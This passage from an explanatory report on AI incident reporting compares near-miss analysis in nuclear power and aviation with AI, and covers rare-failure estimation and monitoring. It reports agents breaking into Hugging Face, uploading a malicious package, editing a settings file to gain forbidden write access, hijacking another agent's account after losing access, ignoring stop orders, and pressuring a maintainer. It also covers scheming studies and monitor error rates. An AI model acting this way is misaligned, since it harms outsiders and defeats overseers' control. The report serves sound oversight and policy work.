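GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. New York lawmakers are considering a second version of the RAISE Act that would give regulators more authority over model development and require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). In Congress, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as the core of a longer draft on frontier AI oversight, including independent evaluation and reporting.

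The main practical objection to requiring near-miss reports is that regulators would receive too many. When Anthropic scanned its old transcripts, its first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and review of those found four serious incidents. Reporting every flag would have meant 2.3 million reports for each serious incident. If companies reported only what remained after review, the number would be manageable, but they would decide for themselves what counted as a near miss.

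A short list of observable events would leave less to developers' judgment. For example, the law could require them to report whenever an agent reaches an outside network without permission, uses credentials nobody gave it, or alters its own logs. Like the crash order, such a list would not require companies to estimate how dangerous an event might have been. It would have caught OpenAI's problem in May. It would not catch a chatbot's harmful advice or a new kind of failure nobody had thought to list, so regulators would still need a broader category for those. How long the list should be also depends on how well near misses predict accidents.

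California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible, since a regulator of catastrophic risk doesn't need to know about a stolen laptop. But it does not justify leaving out an intrusion that the AI system itself carried out.

The strongest argument for making reporting laws cover internal tests is that the 2026 break-ins happened during such tests. Developers can object that tests are meant to provoke failures, and that a company forced to report every failure might test less. Exempting behaviour that stays inside the test environment would answer much of this objection. Companies would still have to report an agent that reached somebody else's computer, since the owner is affected whatever the test was for.

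Different rules in every state would add to the burden. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* criticises New York's 72-hour deadline as one more standard that differs from California's. As a partial remedy, California's emergency office can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. No federal law yet sets such a standard.

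### Who investigates, and who can use the findings?

A report gives a regulator the company's own account, which may be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI allowed outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, but only events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the earlier warnings in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An investigation with these limits can show what the agents did, but is much less useful for finding out why people failed to stop them.

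GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a permanent agency to conduct them, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. An agency with the power to demand records would not have to accept a company's choice of dates. But it would need expert staff and would gain access to trade secrets and details of unrepaired security flaws.

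These risks are one reason California and New York keep incident reports out of public-records requests. California will publish an annual summary from 2027 with names removed. But if only two or three incidents happen in a year, the state may be unable to say much without identifying the companies. Other developers would then learn little about avoiding the same mistakes, and victims might never discover that a report about their case existed. A regulator could share technical details with other developers quickly and confidentially, then publish more once companies had fixed the flaws.

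Companies also have a legal reason to say as little as possible. Hoefer points out that a candid record of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. GovAI suggests trying *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes something similar and adds that governments could punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

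A safe harbour that barred all lawsuits over a reported incident could leave victims worse off, because a company that had injured someone could escape liability by filing a report. Protecting only the report from use as evidence is fairer. American law takes roughly this approach to transport accidents. Parties in a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators gather. An AI company's report could have similar protection, while victims kept the right to demand the underlying logs and to sue.

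## Can near misses stand in for accidents?

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so regulators who study them could learn about a danger before it hurts many people. But few AI laws require companies to report them. Whether such reports would help depends on how often near misses and disasters have the same causes.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that became famous among safety managers. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Textbooks draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969, Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at a different triangle, with 600 near misses for every serious injury.

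Heinrich's claim was about 330 accidents of the same kind, but many managers concluded more broadly that preventing enough small accidents would reduce the large ones in proportion. A workplace has many kinds of accident, and some are far more likely to kill than others. Suppose a factory has 1,000 slips a year, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone, and ten gas leaks, each with a one-in-100 chance. It can expect 0.11 deaths a year, and the leaks account for 0.10 of them. If the managers halve the slips, the total number of small accidents falls by almost 50%, but the expected number of deaths falls by less than 5%.

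National figures show a similar split. Between 2009 and 2019, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell by about a fifth, while the rate of fatal injuries among all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. Some of the fall may be because workers reported fewer of their minor injuries.

A small event is useful evidence about a disaster when it is one of the steps by which the disaster could happen. On April 20, 2010, executives from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That evening the well blew out and 11 people died. The injury record contained no information about the well, but a pressure test earlier that day did. The crew misread the test as showing that the well was sealed.

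### From a real event to the chance of an accident

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that looks for *precursors*, events that complete part of a known route to an accident. In this programme, an accident means severe damage to a reactor's core. Analysts take an actual event at a plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to such damage.

They do this with an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with a mishap and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. Suppose a plant loses its main supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, and one of the backups fails too. The core will now be damaged only if the last backup also fails, with a probability of 1 in 50, and the operators then fail to restore cooling in time, with a probability of 1 in 20. Multiplying these gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage.

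Equipment can also be broken when nothing else goes wrong. If a backup pump is broken for a tenth of a year, and the plant needs it once in ten years on average, there is about a 1% chance of needing it while it is broken. If the remaining equipment would then fail one time in 100, the broken pump added about one in 10,000 to the chance of core damage. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, as an "important" precursor at one in 10,000, and as a "significant" one at one in 1,000.

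Adding up the probabilities gives an expected number of accidents. If the country's reactors have two precursors a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage, then

2 × 0.001 = 0.002 expected accidents a year,

or one every 500 years. By the rule of three, a regulator who counted only accidents would need 1,500 years without one to show that the rate was this low.

However, the estimate is only as accurate as the event trees. After ten years the regulator would have about 20 precursors, and that count is fairly precise, since it is compatible with a true average from about 12 to 31. But the 1-in-1,000 probabilities from the event trees could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and collecting more precursors would not correct them.

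### The first precursor study

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports that American nuclear plants had filed from 1969 to 1979. They selected events that disabled a safety function, weakened more than one, or were unusual mishaps, such as a total loss of outside power. They found 169 precursors and classed 52 of them as significant.

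An estimate based on near misses at nuclear reactors put the rate of severe core-damage accidents between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. With about 70 reactors then operating in the United States, that would mean one every three to eight years. In 1975, the government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

About half of the new estimate came from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which did damage the core. The director of the centre that carried out the study wrote in the preface that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

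The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the study and concluded that it had overestimated the risk by a factor of 30, according to an NRC memo, *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983). The reviewers objected that the event trees were too generic to reflect the equipment at real plants, that they gave operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the 169 events were irrelevant.

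These were reasonable objections, but they explained only part of the factor of 30. The institute also counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those later years, which automatically lowers the rate. And it assumed that the repairs made after Three Mile Island would work, which matters for the risk in 1983 but not for the risk in the 1970s. After considering the criticism, the NRC's contractors reduced their estimate by only about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

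The estimated risk fell afterwards. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives an estimate of 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, based on the precursors of 1980 and 1981. From 1980 to 2024, American reactors ran for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another severe core-damage accident. We would expect about eight accidents over that time at the lowest rate in the 1982 study, and fewer than one at the later rate. The clean record fits the later estimate, but it doesn't show whether the earlier one was wrong or the plants became safer.

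Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, thought the programme was most reliable for ranking events and least reliable for estimating the frequency of core damage. Each further branch of an event tree relies more on calculation and less on observation, and some branches had little data behind them. The failure rate for one important backup system was based on only eight events. He still considered the list of 52 a "reasonably defensible" selection of the most serious of the 19,400 events, although reviewers had raised substantive doubts about the probabilities assigned to those events.

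### What pilots' confidential reports can measure

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System exists to pass on warnings from near misses. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

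The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They are useful for showing that a problem exists and how it arises, such as two similar radio call signs that crews keep confusing. Like voluntary reports of drug reactions, they cannot measure how often a problem happens, because nobody knows what share of pilots file a report. NASA also does not verify most of the reports.

Nuclear plants, by contrast, have to report safety failures by law, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant who would notice an omission. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Analysts can therefore divide the number of precursors by the number of reactor-years to get a rate. AI developers could learn from a confidential reporting system how agents get around restrictions, but not whether agents were doing so more often.

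### Why people find near misses reassuring

People may not act on a near miss even when it is well documented. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

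How people respond to a near miss depends on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. The risk-communication consultant Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting near misses*, is less hopeful about using such descriptions to make people careful. He reads this research as showing that stressing how lucky people were only makes them about as careful as people who never heard of the near miss.

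Sandman also points out that feeling reassured by near misses can be rational. An increase in near misses should worry someone who already knows that one in 50 of that kind becomes an accident, but if the ratio is unknown, each harmless near miss is some evidence that accidents are less likely. If we start with no opinion about the ratio and then see 98 harmless near misses, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a perfect record gives a 1% chance that the next one will be an accident.

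But the risk also depends on how often near misses happen. If those 98 took place over two years, a 1% chance of an accident each time still implies about one accident every two years. That rate would be alarming for the organisation, even though the risk from any single near miss is low.

Hindsight creates the opposite error by making earlier warnings seem more significant than they were. Sandman observes that after an accident, investigators look for earlier warnings and almost always find some, but nobody catalogues the similar events that led to nothing. This is partly why OpenAI's early signals before the Hugging Face break-in look damning.

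### 698 incidents from public posts

Nobody collects reports of AI near misses as systematically as the NRC does for nuclear plants, but users often post screenshots when an AI system does something alarming. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used such posts to look for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's users or developers want. They also included related behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to those wishes.

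The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, mainly for the strength of the evidence. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents.

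Most of the 698 were minor: 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3. More discussion alone does not easily explain the rise, but more use of agents might. OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several companies released stronger coding models before March. If people used agents five times as much by the end, the rate of incidents per task would have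 stayed about the same. The researchers had no usage data and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of greater use or different posting habits from a change in the models' behaviour.

They also had to trust screenshots, which anyone can fake. To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the model agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other. But only about one in 200 screened posts passed the threshold, so if the model wrongly accepted just one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 accepted posts would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule out that error rate.

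The sample is also skewed towards people who use X and understand AI tools, and it misses anyone whose employer forbids posting internal material. Many of the incidents may be ordinary malfunctions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command that deleted a live system holding two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions could explain the more severe harms in their collection better than scheming does.

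This collection is good evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories. It is much weaker evidence of a fivefold increase in danger.

### Which agent incidents are on the way to something worse?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe ignoring instructions and lying to users as precursors to more serious scheming. Under the NRC's standard, an incident would count as a precursor only if someone could describe the remaining steps to an accident. The researchers' scores also don't measure how close an incident came to disaster, because a well-documented minor event can score higher than a poorly documented serious one. The table compares three incidents from their collection with two from companies' tests in 2026.

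| Incident | What the agent had already done | What serious harm would still have required |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code deletes the students' work | Destroyed real data with a single command | Similar access to a system on which lives depend |
| A Gemini agent edits a settings file so that it can write to files it was only allowed to read | Removed a limit on its own actions | A harmful use of the new access that nobody noticed |
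| An agent publishes an attack on a programmer who rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used software library | Put pressure on the person who guarded the library | The programmer giving in, and the code being dangerous |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Left their test environment, obtained passwords or keys, and entered another company's systems | A target where the damage would injure people |
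| A Claude model uploads a malicious package to a public library | Got the package onto 15 real systems | More time before removal, or installation on more critical systems |

The last two are the clearest precursors. In both cases, an agent got past defences meant to protect outsiders, and the choice of target or another organisation's quick response did much to limit the damage. The attack on the programmer was the only incident to score 8, but it was several steps further from a disaster.

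It is harder to judge whether the data deletion is a precursor to a worse accident, because that depends on how companies deploy such agents. The agent already had the skill to cause a worse accident and lacked only access to more important systems. If hospitals or power companies give similar agents similar access to their systems, the same mistake could kill people.

Precursor analysis is of little use for harms that build up gradually. A person who becomes dependent on a chatbot does not pass a series of barriers that an analyst could check.

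### What a model of AI accidents would need

To calculate a probability for the Hugging Face break-in, analysts would need to know which mishaps can start an accident, which barriers should stop each one, and how often those barriers fail. They would also need to know how many agents work with similar access to turn probabilities for single events into an accident rate.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in what the agent perceived, understood or decided. Each kind suggests a different barrier, such as filtering an agent's inputs or blocking web pages known to be malicious. Investigators can use this classification to examine incidents one at a time, but it does not supply failure rates.

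The argument against using precursor probabilities for AI is that nobody could credibly estimate the rates they depend on. Suppose an agent has reached the internet without permission, and a serious accident would take four more steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 10,000. If each of the four probabilities could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 810,000. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a likely error closer to a factor of nine. But the errors may not be independent, because analysts who underestimate an agent's ability to get past one barrier will probably underestimate its ability to get past the others.

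Unlike a broken pump, an agent can also search for a way past a barrier. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past it, an agent that makes 200 different attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures would soon be out of date too, because the next model might succeed more often.

Even the nuclear industry, with far more stable equipment, missed some routes to an accident. In 1978, someone at the Rancho Seco plant in California dropped a light bulb into a control panel. This cut power to many instruments, and the reactor then cooled dangerously fast. Minogue thought the event arguably belonged to a class of accident that earlier risk models had left out. Sattison expects a precursor programme to have mature risk models, which AI lacks. But he also gives a reason to start before the models are complete, since a worrying event that fits no known route shows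 analysts where their models may be inadequate.

### Ranking events without exact probabilities

A regulator can decide which reports to investigate first without exact probabilities. If every estimate is 30 times too high, as the industry claimed about the 1982 study, the events still rank in the same order.

Analysts can sometimes use logs to rank near misses by how close they came to disaster, without estimating any probabilities. Suppose one route to disaster requires an agent to reach the internet, steal a password, break into an outside system and damage something that lives depend on. An agent that has completed the first three steps is at least as close to disaster as an otherwise identical agent that has completed only the first.

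Events on different routes are harder to rank. Deciding whether the break-in at Hugging Face was more dangerous than the deletion of the students' work requires at least a rough idea of how likely each remaining step is. Errors that affect one route more than another can also reverse the ranking. A regulator cannot tell from a ranking whether even the top event is dangerous enough to justify taking a product off the market.

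Ranking is still worth the effort, because a few events can account for most of the risk. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports 74 precursors at American nuclear plants from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

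## Can tests and monitoring estimate a rare failure before it does harm?

People can learn from a near miss only after it happens, and by then the system may have millions of users. Developers would rather know before release how often a model will fail, but ordinary tests reveal little about the rarest failures. By the rule of three, a model that handles 1,000 test queries without a failure could still fail three times in 1,000, and people send language models billions of queries a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test, and companies have begun to search records of their models' past behavior.

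### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A language model generates text partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this randomness to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in a test.

Researchers can start by estimating each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can send the same query many times and count the bad answers, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence. Even if two queries have each produced a hundred safe answers, one might get a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a billion.

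Next, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other outliers, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high enough scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n queries, the worst query should score at about the level that a share 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S equal to 1/n gives that level:

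Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The formula p = exp(−exp(−Q)) then turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the single worst has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line through those two points has slope a = −5.68 and intercept b = −19.5. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the line gives Q = −1.41, which corresponds to p = 1.7%. The developer should therefore expect users to send at least one query that produces a harmful answer about one time in 60, far more often than any query in the test.

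The forecast is very sensitive to the few data points it is based on. If the worst test query had a chance of one in 100,000 instead, the forecast would fall from one in 60 to about one in 3,000.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they generated up to 100,000 queries asking how to make it, forecast from at most 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results from the larger set. They also tested whether different job instructions would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the factor by which each method's forecasts were typically off, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

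| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| The highest elicitation probability in a deployment | 50 | 250 |
| The share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| The chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |
| The share of job instructions that produce a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

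The errors averaged in the first row vary widely. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the researchers' method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

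In a more realistic check, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. The task was also easier, because with 100 to 500 answers per query they could hardly measure probabilities below one in 500.

None of the checks went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. Forecasting a billion queries from 1,000 would extend the same line a thousand times further, and nobody has compared forecasts that far out with real outcomes.

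### Sampling where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* is another way to measure a rare failure. The tester deliberately chooses inputs that are likely to cause it, then corrects for having done so. If an input x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

P(failure) = average over test inputs of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x fails, 0 if not).

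Suppose one request in 100,000 is of an unusual type, and the model fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. The true failure rate is one in a million, so a tester using ordinary requests would need about a million to see one failure. If half of the test requests are of the unusual type, 1,000 requests will produce about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the unusual type's share of ordinary requests divided by its share of test requests, which is (1/100,000)/(1/2), or one in 50,000. Adding the 50 weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of one in a million with a thousandth as many requests.

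Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token, meaning a word or part of a word. They used three tiny models with one to four layers. The true rates, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extends it beyond the values in the sample. Both beat ordinary sampling. But the inputs were artificial strings of independently chosen tokens, and a single token is much simpler than the harmful plans or advice that people worry about.

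Importance sampling also fails if the tester can't find any input that triggers the failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this often happens with the rarest outputs, and the estimate then falls to zero. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

That paper instead breaks a rare event into stages. If 10% of inputs produce a mild version of the failure, 10% of those produce a worse version, and so on, the probability of passing five stages is one in 100,000, but the tester only has to measure a probability of 10% at each stage. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a similar method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their inner workings. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often artificial prompts led to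 extremely long answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, intervene while the model is writing an answer, shifting computation towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in a failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample many answers to the same query. They create a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect answers from that version, and weight each by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models.

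The same study shows how much a single try can miss. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

### When real use differs from the test

All of these methods estimate how often a model fails on a particular mix of inputs. The estimate predicts failures in real use only if users send a similar mix. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and people may find new uses for a model. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as failure rates in deployment.

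Even a small change in a question's wording can affect the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question in 25 ways without trying to trick the model under test. For one question to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording, a 300-million-fold increase. Estimating the risk for many wordings is therefore much more useful than estimating it precisely for one. Angell and colleagues could predict the worst risk among unseen queries fairly well, but those queries were rewordings from the same set.

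Developers can make the test mix more realistic by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes having a new model write fresh replies to a representative set of past conversations, then counting the bad replies. OpenAI measures the same behaviours after release to check the prediction. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder. Predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting the rate. The method also counts only the failures it observes, so it provides little information about failures that occur less than about once in the number of conversations replayed.

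Wu and Hilton suggest responding to the mismatch differently, by testing on a mix of inputs so broad that anything the model might meet has at least a tiny probability of appearing. If the resulting estimate showed that the model could do something catastrophic, developers would have a warning, though not a real-world failure rate. The approach might even work on a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a large model.

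### Rebuilding the conditions of an incident

After an incident, a developer knows at least one set of conditions in which its model fails. Anthropic used its 2026 break-ins to build a simulated hacking exercise on a fake internet that could not be solved within the permitted limits. It then counted how often models took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into another organisation's system. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded the malicious package in the real incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Among later models, the rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

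A failure can be this common in a test and still be very rare overall, because

overall rate = P(conditions arise) × P(failure in those conditions).

If one run in 41,000 met the conditions that can trigger the failure and 82% of those runs ended in harm, the overall rate of harm would be one in 50,000. A developer would have only a 2% chance of seeing the failure in 1,000 ordinary test runs, but a 97% chance of seeing it in two runs under those conditions.

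It is hard to know which conditions to test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice, so it can't predict the number of incidents from the 82% failure rate. The improvement to 33% wouldn't guarantee fewer incidents either, because if companies put the newer model in these conditions two and a half times as often, the number of failures would be about the same.

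Anthropic expects the percentages to be higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, correctly, since the runs were simulations. But Mythos 5 had reasoned in much the same way on the real internet, so this doesn't make the result harmless.

Anthropic also replayed the original transcripts, restarting models just before something went wrong. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading the malicious package, it went ahead again in about 77% of replays, while Opus 5 never did. But in a different incident Opus 5 went ahead almost every time, so replaying only one incident would have given a misleading picture of whether the newer model was safer.

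Replays can also show whether the original outcome was typical. In one break-in, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, which looked reassuring. When Anthropic restarted that model from the same point, it backed down within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. (It might still have stopped later.)

Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. Because this shows that the attack was possible in the simulation, the production models' results are stronger evidence about their behavior, though only in this simplified scenario.

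### One harmful run in 50,000

Monitoring avoids the problem of choosing realistic test conditions, since it examines what models do in real use. But when failures are rare, most alerts will be false even if the monitor is very accurate.

Suppose one run in 50,000 is harmful. A monitor has 99% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 99% of harmful runs, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 50 million runs, 1,000 are harmful and the monitor flags 990 of them. It also flags about 50,000 of the harmless runs. The share of alerts that are right is

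990 / (990 + 49,999) ≈ 1.9%.

Further review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose each reviewer, human or AI, confirms 95% of the harmful runs they see and mistakenly confirms 1% of the harmless ones:

| After | Harmful runs still flagged | Harmless runs still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 990 | 49,999 | 1.9% |
| A first review | 941 | 500 | 65% |
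| A second review | 893 | 5 | 99% |

Each stage also misses some harmful runs. By the end, the company has missed 107 of the 1,000, compared with ten after the monitor alone. The gain from review is much smaller if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor. If the first reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, only about 9% of the remaining flags would be correct.

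Reviewers may also stop taking alerts seriously. When 98% of alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 98% of the time. Anthropic similarly found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use too long.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins used stages like these. The first scan left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check. The search found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run for every 69 million transcripts. This is not the rate at which Claude breaks into systems when it can, because most of the transcripts came from settings where a break-in was unlikely or impossible, and nobody knows how many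 runs had both open internet access and a reason to misuse it.

Searching every transcript is still a large improvement on sampling. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. A reviewer who read a random 1% of transcripts would have had only a 7% chance of seeing any of the seven harmful runs.

A search of old transcripts also comes too late to prevent the harm it finds. Anthropic has since added a monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and ends the run. False alarms from an automatic block matter less in tests than in real use. If a monitor wrongly stopped 0.1% of harmless test runs, it would waste some computing time and developers could repeat the runs, but wrongly stopping 0.1% of a hospital's requests could be dangerous.

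### Measuring what the monitor misses

The calculation above takes the monitor's error rates as given, but a company has to measure them. It can estimate how many alerts are false by having people check a sample of the alerts. Estimating how many harmful runs the monitor missed is much harder because, in the example, only ten are hidden among almost 50 million runs that raised no alert. Reviewers would have to read about 13 million of those runs at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful run.

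Companies can instead test a monitor on failures they already know about. Anthropic did this with the three incidents it first reported. One of its existing monitors would probably have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most serious. Catching two out of three is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 9% to 99%. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built them afterwards with that behaviour in mind, so they could perform much worse on a different kind of failure.

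*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US standards agency NIST, describes several obstacles to better measurement, based on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. One obstacle is that the correct answers needed to check a monitor often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or don't exist. Another is *drift*, in which a system's inputs or performance change over time. A false-alarm rate measured in March may be wrong by June if people have started using the system differently. In the example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.102% would add as many alerts as there are harmful runs, so a small drift could look as if the number of harmful runs had doubled. Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to check again.

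A system that runs across many servers may also split its logs between them, so a monitor that reads one log at a time could miss a harmful sequence of steps. More detailed logs would help but would expose more private information. Human reviewers may not keep up with the volume, and companies may be reluctant to pay for reviews of long agent tasks. The participants had not settled how much checking to leave to automated monitors. NIST's report lists these difficulties but does not measure how much each one matters.

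A developer often can't monitor *open-weight* models, because anyone can download and run them on their own computer. If the developer discovers a rare failure after release, it can warn users and publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

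## When can an indicator be trusted in place of observed harm?

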